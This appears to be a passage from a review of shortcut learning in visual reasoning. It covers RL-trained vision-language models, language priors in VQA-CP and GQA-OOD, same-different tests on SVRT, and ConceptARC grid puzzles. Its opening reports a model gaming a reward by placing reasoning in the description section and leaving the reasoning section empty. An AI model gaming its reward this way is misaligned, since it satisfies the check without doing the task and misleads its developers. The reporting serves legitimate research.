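Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) report in *Visionary-R1* that reinforcement learning can itself produce shortcuts. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with plain GRPO on about 273,000 questions from 11 datasets. The model learned to write short, empty reasoning that was good enough for easy training questions but failed on harder ones. When asked how many shipments in a chart had exactly 56 boxes, it wrote only that it needed to look for 56 in the plot, then answered "one" instead of the correct answer, zero.

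The remedy, a method called Visionary-R1, is to make the model describe the picture before it reasons. A separate reward depends on whether the language part of the model can answer the same question from the description alone. On MMStar, a general test of visual reasoning, the original model scored 52.4%, plain GRPO 54.3% and Visionary-R1 66.5%. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, the scores were 61.5%, 61.8% and 69.4%.

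The model also exploited the new reward when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak. It put a short piece of reasoning in the description section and left the reasoning section empty. Xia and colleagues solved this by starting with a strong penalty and gradually reducing it.

These scores show that describing the picture helps, but they are only indirect evidence that plain GRPO taught the model to ignore it. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by removing the pictures from training. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with their diagrams and another with a plain grey image in place of every diagram, then tested both with the real diagrams. Training with diagrams raised the score from 17.5% to 41.3%, while training with grey images still raised it to 30.0%. With a 7B model, training on grey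 images gave 78% of the improvement that training on real diagrams did.

Nearly all the improvement vanished when the researchers removed the diagrams, so the models were using them. An ordinary blind test would have missed the problem. Much of the training had improved how the models used visual information they could already extract, without teaching them to extract more.

Longer training did some harm. After 400 training steps with real diagrams, two 3B models scored about 44% and 45% on the geometry benchmark, but they got worse at finding a named point on a graph and reading its coordinate. Their accuracy on that task, measured on pairs of pictures with different answers, fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

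Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, found a similar mismatch in three families of models. Average benchmark scores rose at each stage of training, but the number of questions that a model got right with the picture and wrong with a black image did not rise consistently. This measure of vision can understate progress, because a model that gets better at guessing without the picture loses credit for questions it now guesses correctly, even if its vision is unchanged.

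Ye and colleagues then designed questions that a model cannot answer without searching the picture. One asks for the *x*-coordinate of the lowest point on a graph, without naming the point. Each graph has a second version with a relevant detail changed, which usually changes the answer. After training on graphs with 8 or 12 points, a 7B model improved from 42.5% to 87.5% on graphs with 20 points. Training on grey images gave almost no improvement. Adding a caption that contained the answer to the training pictures reduced the gain by nearly two thirds. Visionary-R1, by contrast, benefited from captions because it had to write them itself.

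The model could also combine separately learned skills. Ye and colleagues trained it to identify the lowest point and, in separate questions, to read the coordinate of a named point. On questions that required both skills, it scored about four points lower than a model trained on those questions directly, a difference that could be due to chance. The combination is simpler than the one Li, Zhang and colleagues tested, and all the graphs look alike. But here the model had to use the picture to earn a reward for either skill, and it learned both well enough to combine them.

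## Changing the answer statistics in questions about photographs

A cube in CLEVR is as likely to be purple as red, but most roses in photographs are red. If a model learns to expect red roses from text, including the questions and answers it trained on, researchers call that expectation a language prior. They can find out how much a model relies on it by making different answers common in testing than in training.

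### Where the priors come from

People wrote the questions about photographs in the 2015 VQA (Visual Question Answering) dataset, so it lacked CLEVR's control over how often each answer came up. They tended to ask about things they could see, and the answer to most "Is there a ... in the image?" questions is "yes". The choice of photographs adds more patterns. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2020) note in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that the photographs show a surprising number of people surfing and playing Wii.

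*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) reports that a network given only the questions scored 48.2% on the first version of VQA, while SAN, a widely used network also given the photographs, scored 55.9%. The photographs added less than eight points, whereas the pictures in CLEVR added 23 points for a similar network.

A second version, VQA v2, pairs each question with two similar photographs that have different answers. This weakened the prior, and the question-only score fell to 43.0%. But the training and test questions still had the same answer statistics, so a model could gain from the remaining prior.

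### How VQA-CP moves the common answers

Agrawal and colleagues rearranged both versions of VQA into VQA-CP, short for "changing priors". They pooled the training and validation questions and grouped those that share both their first few words and their answer. For example, "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" are in the same group if both answers are "white", but not if one is "black".

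The program then puts each whole group into either the training set or the test set. It chooses groups so that the training set still covers nearly all the words and answers in the test set. The training set may have no question starting "What color is the" with "black" as the right answer, but the word will appear elsewhere in it.

Suppose there are 900 questions with this opening, and the answers are white (400), green (200), black (200) and red (100). The white and green groups go into training and the other two into testing. Suppose also that a model recognises the colour in 60% of photographs, whatever the colour, and answers "white" for the rest. With a random split, "white" is right 44% of the time, so the model scores 60% plus 44% of the remaining 40%, or about 78%. On the new split, "white" is never right, so the model scores 60%. A model that always answers "white" falls from 44%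 to zero.

The table shows what happened when Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested the same designs on VQA v2 and on VQA-CP v2.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Question only | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| Neural module network | 51.6% | 27.5% |
| SAN | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| MCB, winner of a 2016 VQA contest | 59.7% | 36.3% |

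The first row is above zero on VQA-CP only because people sometimes disagreed on the answers. Ten people answered each question, and the scoring gives some credit for answers that only a few of them gave.

Every model given the photographs lost more than 20 points. On questions with numerical answers, they all scored between 11% and 12%, about the same as always giving the most common training answer. SAN scored 38.4% on yes/no questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Poor image recognition alone would not push accuracy below chance, so SAN must have carried over answer patterns from training.

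However, the split makes yes/no questions very difficult. If the "yes" group for "Is there a" goes into the test set, every training question with that opening has the answer "no". A network can get all of these training questions right by always answering "no", and would have to learn from differently worded questions when to answer "yes". The low scores show that networks follow a prior when training rewards it this strongly, but they are weaker evidence of how much a network would rely on a milder one.

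Pretraining on captioned images did not remove the problem. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) tested two pretrained networks in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*. The best version, pretrained on 14 million images, scored 72.1% on VQA v2 but 49.6% on VQA-CP.

### Guessing backwards

VQA-CP became the standard test of whether a method reduces reliance on language priors, and scores on it rose steadily. Teney and colleagues argue that much of this progress was illusory, because the split between training and test data is predictable. For a given question type, answers that are common in training are rare in testing, and vice versa.

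They demonstrated this with a program that ignores the photograph and guesses at random. For each question type, it counts how often each answer appears in the training data and weights its guesses by one divided by that count. If training has 95 "no" answers and 5 "yes" answers, the weights are 1/95 and 1/5, so the program says "yes" 95% of the time. On VQA-CP v2, it got 83.3% of yes/no questions and 49.3% of number questions right. The best published methods in their comparison got 72.8% and 31.1%.

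Teney and colleagues also made an ordinary network, BUTD, output its second-ranked answer instead of its first. They separately trained BUTD with an added penalty for giving a high score to the right answer when the question came with a random photograph. They tested everything on VQA-CP's test set and on 8,000 questions held back from the training set, where the common answers were the same as in training.

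| Method | Yes/no, unchanged | Yes/no, changed | Number, unchanged | Number, changed | Other, unchanged | Other, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards guessing | 55.4% | 83.3% | 11.1% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BUTD | 79.5% | 43.0% | 49.6% | 12.2% | 55.7% | 44.0% |
| BUTD, second choice | 44.1% | 82.4% | 25.0% | 27.6% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| BUTD, random-photograph penalty | 64.2% | 83.9% | 34.4% | 41.6% | 50.5% | 44.2% |

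The penalty raised the overall VQA-CP score from 38.8% to 55.4%, above the best published result in the comparison. But on questions whose answer was not yes, no or a number, the score only went from 44.0% to 44.2%. These questions have so many possible answers that backwards guessing almost never works. A weaker penalty raised the score on them to 46.0%, which may be a real improvement, but a researcher tuning for the overall score would have chosen the stronger penalty.

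Many researchers tuned their methods on the test set because VQA-CP has no official validation set. Trying out settings this way can reveal which answers are common in the test set, information that isn't in the training data. Researchers can therefore unintentionally end up with a method that favors answers that were rare in training.

The usual check that a method had not damaged a network's ordinary performance also failed. Researchers retrained the network on VQA v2 and tested it there, but answers are more evenly distributed in VQA v2, so a method that reverses the training statistics has much less to reverse. With the random-photograph penalty, the network retrained on VQA v2 lost only 2.7 points, while the network trained on VQA-CP lost 10.5 points on the 8,000 held-back questions.

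Two methods raised VQA-CP scores by training networks to look at the parts of a photograph that people consider relevant. According to Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, Shrestha and colleagues later did at least as well by making networks look at random parts, which suggests that the relevance of the parts did not explain the improvement.

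Researchers still use VQA-CP in much the same way. The method in *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias* (Zhao and Jiang, 2026) raises BUTD's overall score from 39.8% to 61.9%. The new scores of 89.2% on yes/no questions and 52.6% on number questions are only a little above those of backwards guessing, while the score on other questions rose by 4.4 points. Retraining on VQA v2 to check ordinary performance shows that the method lowers BUTD's score there by about five points. The results with LXMERT, a larger pretrained network, are more convincing because the score on other questions rose from 48.2% to 62.8%.

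### Scoring common and rare answers separately

Kervadec and colleagues built a benchmark, GQA-OOD, that does not artificially reverse the answer statistics. It starts from GQA, a dataset of about 1.7 million questions that a program generated from descriptions of photographs, much as CLEVR's program generated questions from its scenes. Models train on GQA's usual training set, with its natural patterns intact, and GQA-OOD changes only how they are scored.

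GQA already sorts its questions into groups by type and subject, such as the colour of roses. Kervadec and colleagues keep the groups with uneven answers. They measure evenness with normalised entropy,

−(Σ *p* log *p*) / log *d*,

where *p* is the share of each answer and *d* is the number of different answers. The result is 1 when all answers are equally common, and they keep groups below 0.9. Say that a group has 100 questions about roses, with the answers red (70), white (15), pink (10) and yellow (5). Its normalised entropy is 0.66, so it stays.

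An answer counts as rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. The average here is 25 occurrences, so the limit is 30. Red is common and the other three colours are rare. Because the limit applies to each group separately, red can be a rare answer for violets, so a model gains nothing by learning to avoid "red" in general.

LXMERT scored 59.6% on GQA overall and 49.8% on the rare answers, a loss of about 10 points. Part of that loss is because the uneven groups are harder in general. LXMERT scored 57.7% on the common answers in the same groups, so about eight points is a fairer estimate of the effect of rarity. The gap grows as the definition of "rare" becomes stricter, and on the rarest answers the networks scored about 30 points below their overall accuracy.

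Kervadec and colleagues then tested methods designed to reduce language priors. RUBi and Learned-Mixin train the main network alongside a helper that predicts answers from the question or its type. If the helper already gives "white" a high probability, the main network gains little by learning to predict it too. Both methods remove the helper for testing.

| Method | VQA-CP v2 | GQA-OOD, common answers | GQA-OOD, rare answers |
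|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 40.1% | 49.1% | 42.1% |
| BUTD with RUBi | 44.2% | 40.8% | 35.7% |
| BUTD with Learned-Mixin | 52.0% | 35.9% | 32.2% |

Learned-Mixin had the highest score in this comparison on VQA-CP v2, at 52.0%, yet it got only 32% to 33% of the rare answers in GQA-OOD right, about ten points fewer than BUTD alone. The two scores come from slightly different versions of the method. The 52.0% version has an extra penalty, which Kervadec and colleagues dropped because it made the results on GQA even worse. The methods did reduce the networks' preference for common answers, since the gap between the two GQA-OOD columns shrank, but both scores fell, and the score on common answers fell further.

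### When it makes sense to follow the prior

Even a model that reasons perfectly will do worse on rare answers when the pictures are unclear, so a low score on those answers is not always a sign of poor reasoning. Suppose 80% of roses are red and 20% are white, and a white rose is twice as likely as a red one to produce a particular dim photograph. The odds are then 0.8 × 1 to 0.2 × 2, or two to one in favour of red. "Red" is the best answer, although it will be wrong for some white roses.

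An experiment by Kervadec and colleagues suggests that poor visual recognition explains much of the gap. They gave a small network a correct list of the objects in each photograph, with their attributes and relations, instead of the photograph. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was, even though the training data had the same uneven distribution of answers. With an accurate description of the scene, the network had little to gain from guessing common answers.

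Following the prior is plainly an error when the picture is clear and contradicts it, but neither VQA-CP nor GQA-OOD separates clear pictures from unclear ones.

### What a shifted test needs

VQA-CP's problems suggest that a benchmark's designer should provide a validation set with changed answer statistics, separate from the test set, so that researchers don't have to tune on the test questions. GQA-OOD has one, with about 51,000 questions. The problems also suggest that researchers should score the same trained model on questions with familiar statistics and on questions with changed statistics, as GQA-OOD does, instead of training a second copy.

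A separate validation set is not enough if it has the same kind of shift as the test set, because researchers can still tune their methods to that shift. Teney and colleagues recommend testing on several splits, ranging from no shift to an extreme one, and on several kinds of shift. In a strict version, researchers would tune on one kind and test on another.

One option is to train on one dataset and test on another. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues did this with four datasets, and accuracy fell by at least 5.3 points every time. One cause was the form of the question. In VQA v2, questions about chairs are mostly worded like "What is ... sitting on?", while those in GQA usually ask what kind of furniture something is. A network trained on VQA v2 correctly answered 48% of the questions about chairs in VQA v2 but 38% of those in GQA. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) isolates this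 kind of shift by asking four differently worded versions of the same question about each image.

Testing a model on an unfamiliar dataset can also make it look worse than it is. The standard scoring compares strings of text, so it rejects "on table" if the expected answer is "table". When people judged the answers instead, some scores rose by as much as 33.5 points. The gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar datasets narrowed but did not close.

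### Altered pictures for current models

These splits depend on controlling a model's training data, which is impossible for a vision-language model already trained on much of the internet. Researchers now usually change the picture instead, so that it clearly contradicts what the model has learned. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), five leading models of early 2025 correctly answered every question about ordinary pictures of familiar subjects. On altered versions, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe, they averaged 17% accuracy, and about 76% of their answers were the ones that would be correct for the ordinary picture.

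Newer models do better but still make this error. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) contains 554 pairs of pictures, each pairing an ordinary version with one that has an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, so the altered pictures were clear enough. When the models were wrong about an altered picture, they gave the usual number 77% of the time, far more often than random miscounting would produce. The models were tested with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but switching it on for four of them added only about four points.

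When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal" in the questions, the results hardly changed, so the wording was not the main cause. The models apparently recognised the parrot in the picture and recalled how many legs parrots have. A blind test would miss this shortcut because it withholds the picture, which the models need to recognise the parrot.

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, report a similar drop for GPT-5, from 78.3% on ordinary pictures to 46.7% on altered ones. Their main prompts draw attention to the usual fact before the question, so part of the drop may come from the model relying on the prompt. Larger models are only somewhat more resistant. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL followed the prior in 31.5% of cases with 8 billion parameters and 27.3% with 32 billion.

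A model could fail on altered pictures because it cannot see the relevant detail or because it sees the detail and overrides it. Wang, Wu and colleagues tried to tell these causes apart in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) by putting 16 solved examples in the prompt, without further training. The largest Qwen3-VL model improved by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. Since a few examples are unlikely to teach a model to see the relevant details, it could probably see them already.

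The examples might instead have taught the model to avoid the usual answer, as backwards guessing does on VQA-CP. Accuracy on ordinary pictures held steady overall, which counts against this explanation, because a model that avoided usual answers would get those pictures wrong. In the counting task, however, accuracy fell by 6.3 points on ordinary pictures and rose by 29.4 points on altered ones, so some of that gain may have come from avoiding the usual answer.

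## Whether networks learn "same" and "different" or only familiar shapes

A model may miscount the ears of a four-eared rabbit because it has learned that rabbits have two. Randomly drawn shapes remove that explanation, since the model has no prior knowledge of them. They also allow a simple test of whether a network has learned the rule for "same" and "different". Researchers train the network to distinguish pairs of identical shapes from pairs of different ones, then test it on shapes drawn in another style. The rule still gives the right answers, but a shortcut based on how the training pictures look should fail.

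### The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test

*Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test* (Fleuret, Li and colleagues, 2011) introduced the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), which most of this research uses. Each of its 23 problems has two classes of small black-and-white images, and the solver must find the relation that separates them. In problem 1, each image shows two closed squiggles, which are identical in one class and different in the other. In problem 9, the largest of three shapes is either between the other two or at one end. A program draws every shape at random, so remembering individual shapes doesn't help.

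Fleuret and colleagues showed 20 people one image at a time, told them whether each answer was right, and left the earlier images on the screen. People passed a problem if they gave seven right answers in a row within 35 images. They passed 397 of 460 attempts, and saw about six images on average before they learned the rule. On problem 1, 19 of the 20 people passed, and they learned the rule after about three images.

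The researchers also tested machine-learning methods that relied on simple measurements of the images, and found that some problems had shortcuts. The intended rule in problem 8 is that a small shape lies inside a larger one of the same form. But a test that measured only how widely the black pixels were spread got 91% right, because a small shape outside a large one spreads the pixels more than one inside it. The designers had evened out the average number of black pixels to prevent such clues but missed this one.

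Problem 1 had a less obvious solution. A method that counted black pixels in different parts of the image was wrong 43% of the time after 10,000 training images. Its error fell to 1.6% when it also received Fourier features, which describe an image as a sum of waves. A short calculation suggests why. If *F*(ω) is the Fourier transform of one shape, and an identical shape lies at a displacement *d* from it, the strength of each wave in the image is

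|*F*(ω)|² (2 + 2 cos(ω·*d*)).

The part in brackets falls to zero at regular intervals, which produces stripes that two different shapes would not usually produce. Looking for these stripes is a strange way to judge sameness, but it should work for any shape, though only when the copy is exact. On problem 21, where the copies differ in size and angle, the same features left the error at 50%.

### Memorising arrangements

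Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, trained nine convolutional networks on every SVRT problem. These networks scan an image with small grids of weights, called filters, and combine the results over two to six layers. They learned many of the spatial problems well but did worse on all the same-different problems. On problem 20, where one shape may be the mirror image of the other, the best network was still close to chance after a million training images, whereas people needed about six.

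SVRT problems also differ in how many shapes they show, so Ricci and colleagues built a more controlled test. Its images contain small squares of random black and white pixels. They used the same images for two tasks, classifying the squares as side by side or one above the other, and detecting whether any two squares match. They varied the image size, the square size and the number of squares, and trained new networks on 20 million images for each setting.

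The networks quickly approached 100% accuracy on the spatial task in every setting. On the matching task, more than half of the training runs never rose above chance when the image was more than 60 pixels wide. The size of the squares made little difference, although a 3-by-3-pixel square has only 512 possible patterns and a 7-by-7 square has about 560 trillion. A network that memorised patterns should have struggled with the larger squares.

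Ricci and colleagues suggest that the networks learned "subtraction templates". A subtraction template is a filter with positive weights in one region and negative weights in another, so two identical squares in those regions cancel out. Each template works for any pattern, but only for two squares in a particular position relative to each other. An image 180 pixels wide allows about ten times as many relative positions as one 60 pixels wide, so the network needs many more templates. Ricci and colleagues say the networks rely on rote memorization, by which they mean memorizing arrangements of shapes.

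This explains why image size mattered and square size did not. It fits less well with the drop in accuracy when the researchers added more squares, because the same templates should work in a crowded image. Ricci and colleagues also trained and scored each network on images from a single setting. Their results show which settings were hard to learn, but a network that succeeded could have learned either a general rule or a large enough set of templates.

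### What slow learning says about mechanism

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, got much better results with ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. They took a version pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on 28,000 images from each SVRT problem. On every problem, it classified more than 90% of 11,200 new images correctly. With only 1,000 training images, or without the pretraining, accuracy fell more on the same-different problems than on the spatial ones.

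Ricci and colleagues had argued that visual reasoning may depend on attention and perceptual grouping, which in the brain involve feedback from later processing stages to earlier ones. ResNet-50 has no such feedback, so its scores show that feedback isn't necessary for SVRT.

Funke and colleagues also argue that slow learning is weak evidence about how a system solves a task. Adults come to SVRT with a lifetime of visual experience, and "same" might be just as hard to learn for a human visual system without it. Changing a network's depth or training method can also make a task much easier to learn. *Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components* found that people's brain activity differed between sameness and spatial problems, and interprets this as a sign of working memory and attention, but a network could solve the same problems in another way.

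ResNet-50's success doesn't show that it learned the rule either, because the same programs drew the training and test images. Another experiment by Funke and colleagues shows that such a score can mislead. They trained a ResNet-50 on 14,000 images to tell whether a picture contained a closed outline among some stray lines. It classified 99.95% of new images in the same style correctly, and it also worked on curved outlines. But its accuracy fell almost to chance on some images with different line widths or colours. People got 88% right with black lines and 91% with white ones.

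A version of the network limited to patches 33 pixels wide still got nearly 90% right. It relied on an accident of the drawing program. The segments of the stray lines were always at least 32 pixels long, so a loose end on a shorter segment meant the outline was open. The full ResNet-50 probably didn't depend on this clue, because it still did well when some of the stray lines had short segments.

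### Redrawing problem 1

Puebla and Bowers (2022) applied the same kind of test to sameness in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?* They fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50 networks on 28,000 images from SVRT problem 1, then tested the networks on 5,600 new images in the original style and 5,600 in each of nine other styles.

Their measure, AUC, is the probability that the network gives a random "same" image a higher "same" score than a random "different" image. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gets 1. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't penalise a network that ranks the images correctly but sets the cutoff between "same" and "different" in the wrong place. The networks scored above 0.9 in the original style. The table shows the best version's scores in the other styles.

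| Style | What makes a pair "different" | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular polygons | Two separate polygons | 0.8 or more |
| Regular polygons | Two separate polygons | 0.8 or more |
| Open outlines | Two separate outlines | 0.8 or more |
| Lines two pixels wide instead of one | Two separate polygons | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Scrambled | One shape has the other's parts, moved around | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Random line colour | Two separate polygons | 0.7 or less |
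| Filled in black | Two separate polygons | 0.7 or less |
| Angular lines | One shape is the mirror image of the other | 0.7 or less |
| Arrows | The arrowheads point the other way | 0.7 or less |

The results for thicker lines, coloured lines and filled shapes are the most informative, because these styles change how the polygons look but not how the two shapes in a "different" pair differ. The networks handled the plain polygons well and these versions less well, so they must have learned something that depended on thin black outlines. Versions of ResNet with 18 to 152 layers showed the same overall pattern.

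The networks might have learned the rule but failed to process the unfamiliar shapes properly. To test this, Puebla and Bowers trained them at the same time on a second task, using pictures in all the styles. The task was to classify whether the lower shape was to the left or right of the upper one. The networks did this almost perfectly, but the ResNets still did badly on sameness with the angular lines and arrows. However, a network can locate a shape without registering its exact outline, so this rules out only the crudest perception errors.

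More varied training helped. Puebla and Bowers trained networks on the original images and eight of the other styles, then tested them on the ninth. A relation network, which compares every pair of locations in the image, scored at least 0.8 on every style except the angular lines and arrows. In most of the styles, a "different" pair consists of two unrelated shapes, so a network could succeed by checking whether they are roughly alike. The angular lines and arrows require a finer comparison, because the two shapes in a "different" pair have the same parts. The low scores may therefore come from this finer comparison as well as the new style.

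Another of their tests avoids this problem. They trained the networks on all ten styles, including the angular lines, and tested them on four new ones. One of these, connected squares, was the angular-line style with a horizontal stroke added to each shape. The networks had already learned to tell an angular line from its mirror image, and the extra stroke didn't change which pairs matched. Their AUC was still 0.7 or less, mostly because they gave high "same" scores to pairs of different shapes. Their failure after such a small change is good evidence that they had learned each style separately.

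When Puebla and Bowers gave a network each shape in a separate image, its AUC on connected squares rose to between 0.8 and 0.9, so part of the difficulty was separating the two shapes within one picture. But the networks still did not do well in every style.

Newer designs had similar limits. Puebla and Bowers (2023), in *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*, tested five networks with features such as separate representations for each object or a memory for storing them. They used the same 28,000 training images and 14 test styles. Three tended to do better than ResNet-50 on the styles where it was least accurate, but none had high accuracy on all of them. One network with an external memory performed at chance even in the original style, and learned the task only when each shape was in the centre of its own image.

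Puebla told Quanta Magazine that convolutional networks were very unlikely to solve the problem by themselves. Funke agreed that the networks had not generalized the concept, but warned against concluding that no convolutional network could learn it.

### From squiggles to photographs

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found a network that generalized across a much larger change of style. They used CLIP, a model pretrained to match 400 million images with their captions. The best version was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and can compare any two of them from its first layer, whereas a convolutional network can compare distant parts of an image only in its later layers.

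They trained each copy of this network on 6,400 images in one of four styles, then tested it on 6,400 images of unseen objects in every style. The table shows the median accuracy over five training runs. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training images | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured, textured shapes | Photographs of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
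| Handwritten characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured, textured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs of objects | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

The network trained on squiggles lost less than three points on photographs, so it can't have relied on templates for black outlines. It could still have been checking whether pixels matched, because the two objects in a "same" pair were exact copies in all four styles. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore tested the networks on 1,024 realistic 3D scenes, in which the two objects stood at different angles and no pair matched pixel for pixel. The CLIP transformers got 80% to 90% right without training on such scenes. A CLIP-pretrained ResNet-50, which had scored 82.0% on photographs after training on squiggles, did not transfer consistently to the 3D scenes. The transformers' results are the strongest evidence that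 a network can learn a general relation.

Training on photographs did not transfer to squiggles, apparently because the network learned to compare colours and textures. This shortcut worked in training, but squiggles have neither. Tartaglini and colleagues tested for the shortcut with pairs that had the same colour and texture but different shapes. A network trained on the coloured shapes called these pairs "same" 89% of the time, compared with only 2% for a network trained on the same shapes in plain grey. The training images therefore affect which rule a network learns, even when its score on familiar images is perfect.

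One of the five training runs on squiggles did much worse on the other styles. Before this training, CLIP had already seen many photographs, with captions that may have included phrases such as "two of". A simple classifier using CLIP's representations from before the squiggle training got between 80% and 100% right when trained and tested on the same style. The squiggles may therefore have taught the network to use a distinction it could already make. In the four main tests, the "different" pairs were unrelated objects, so the high scores don't show whether the network would distinguish an object from its mirror image.

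### Changing only the training method

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) trained the small convolutional networks that Ricci and colleagues had tested, from scratch, on Puebla and Bowers's nine styles and the original one. With ordinary training, the networks stayed at about 50% accuracy on almost every style, even on new images in styles they had trained on.

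The researchers then used the same images for meta-learning, which trains a network to learn quickly from a few examples. They divided the images into small sets, each in a single style, with 4 to 10 labelled practice images and three test images. The network first adjusts its weights θ to the practice images:

θ′ = θ − α∇*L*(θ),

where *L* is its error on those images and α sets the size of the adjustment. The training then changes the starting weights θ so that the adjusted weights θ′ do better on the three test images. Memorising the practice images doesn't help with this, so the network has to learn something that carries over to other images.

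A network with six convolutional layers became almost perfect on the familiar styles. Gupta and colleagues then trained it on 1,000 of these small sets from each of nine styles and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each style. It got about 95% or more right on seven of the ten. It did worse on the scrambled shapes, arrows and angular lines, although it beat chance even on the angular lines.

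These results support Funke's warning, because the earlier failures did not come from the network's design alone. They are weaker evidence that the network can apply a rule to a new style without help. The network adjusts to a few labelled images in the new style before it answers, while Puebla and Bowers gave their networks none. Ten images are probably too few to teach the relation from scratch, but the network could learn from them which features to compare. Testing it without these images would show how much they matter.

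Some new styles were closer in appearance to the training shapes than others. Regular polygons look similar to irregular ones, so a network trained on irregular polygons could score well on regular ones by using a flexible template. Filled shapes are a harder test, and the network also did well on them. Its scores were lower in the three styles where the two shapes in a "different" pair share the same parts. The network may have learned a general but coarse comparison that works in new styles as long as the differences are large.

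Another approach is to build the comparison into the network. The model in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) represents each object as a string of bits and compares only the bits in matching positions. The result depends on which bits match, whatever the objects are. Accuracy falls only slightly when the model trains on very few objects. On unseen shapes, however, the model loses as much accuracy as transformers do, even though the rules it learned still apply. Part of the loss probably occurs when the model turns an unfamiliar shape into bits, before any comparison.

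## Grid puzzles solved by unintended rules

Researchers have to use the pictures a convolutional network gets wrong to infer what it has learned. A language model can also state its rule in words, which researchers can compare with the intended rule. They have done this with grid puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) and similar benchmarks, in which every task has its own rule.

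### The ARC format

ARC grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. Each task contains example pairs of input and output grids, called demonstrations, and one or more new grids to transform, called test inputs. The output may differ in size from the input, so the solver also has to work out the output's dimensions.

A network can learn RAVEN's small stock of rules from thousands of examples, but an ARC solver has to work out a new rule from a handful. Chollet therefore assumed that solvers start with some basic knowledge that people have at birth or acquire very early. This includes knowing that scenes contain objects, comparing small numbers, and understanding simple geometry such as lines, symmetry and containment. He also assumed that solvers prefer simple explanations, because more than one rule usually fits a few demonstrations.

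Chollet wrote 1,000 tasks and published 800 of them. The program that won a 2020 competition solved 21% of 100 hidden tasks. It searched for a sequence of hand-written grid operations that turned each demonstration's input into its output, then ran that sequence on the test input. Such a sequence has to fit the demonstrations, but it may have nothing to do with the concept Chollet had in mind. By the end of 2024, a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3 had scored 88% on another set of 100 non-public tasks.

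### Sixteen concepts

Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) point out in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* that a program may solve an ARC task about counting without being able to count. Their benchmark therefore tests each of 16 concepts with ten hand-made tasks, each with three test inputs, 480 in all.

Tasks for the same concept can differ considerably. In one task about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape. In another, it keeps only the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, it compares the two halves of a grid, then copies both if they match and only the left half if they don't.

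The table shows average scores for 415 people, who each saw a selection of the tasks, and for OpenAI's GPT-4, which received the grids as text. Both had three attempts at each test input.

| Concept | What a solver has to do | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above and below | Tell which objects are higher or lower than others | 90% | 23% |
| Center | Find the object or colour in the middle | 94% | 33% |
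| Filled and not filled | Tell solid shapes from outlines | 96% | 17% |
| Horizontal and vertical | Tell the two directions apart | 91% | 27% |
| Inside and outside | Tell what lies within a shape | 91% | 10% |
| Same and different | Compare shapes, directions or patterns | 88% | 17% |
| Top and bottom, 2D | Find the top or bottom object | 95% | 23% |
| Top and bottom, 3D | Tell which overlapping shape lies over the others | 93% | 20% |
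| Clean up | Remove stray cells | 97% | 20% |
| Complete shape | Fill in what is missing | 85% | 23% |
| Copy | Reproduce an object | 94% | 23% |
| Count | Show how many of something there are | 88% | 13% |
| Extend to boundary | Lengthen a line until it reaches an edge | 93% | 7% |
| Extract objects | Output an object without its surroundings | 86% | 3% |
| Move to boundary | Move an object until it reaches an edge | 91% | 20% |
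| Order | Arrange objects by size or another property | 83% | 27% |

People averaged 91% across the concepts, the winning program from the 2020 competition averaged 51%, and GPT-4 averaged 19%. The winning program did much better than it had on the hidden ARC tasks because Moskvichev and colleagues had deliberately made their tasks easier.

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* acknowledges that a few of its tasks have shortcuts. In some, for example, the correct output is just a copy of the input. The paper argues that no program is likely to solve most of a concept's ten tasks through shortcuts. That argument is reasonable for a program with a fixed set of tricks, but a language model can come up with a new shortcut for every task.

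### Sorting the rules by hand

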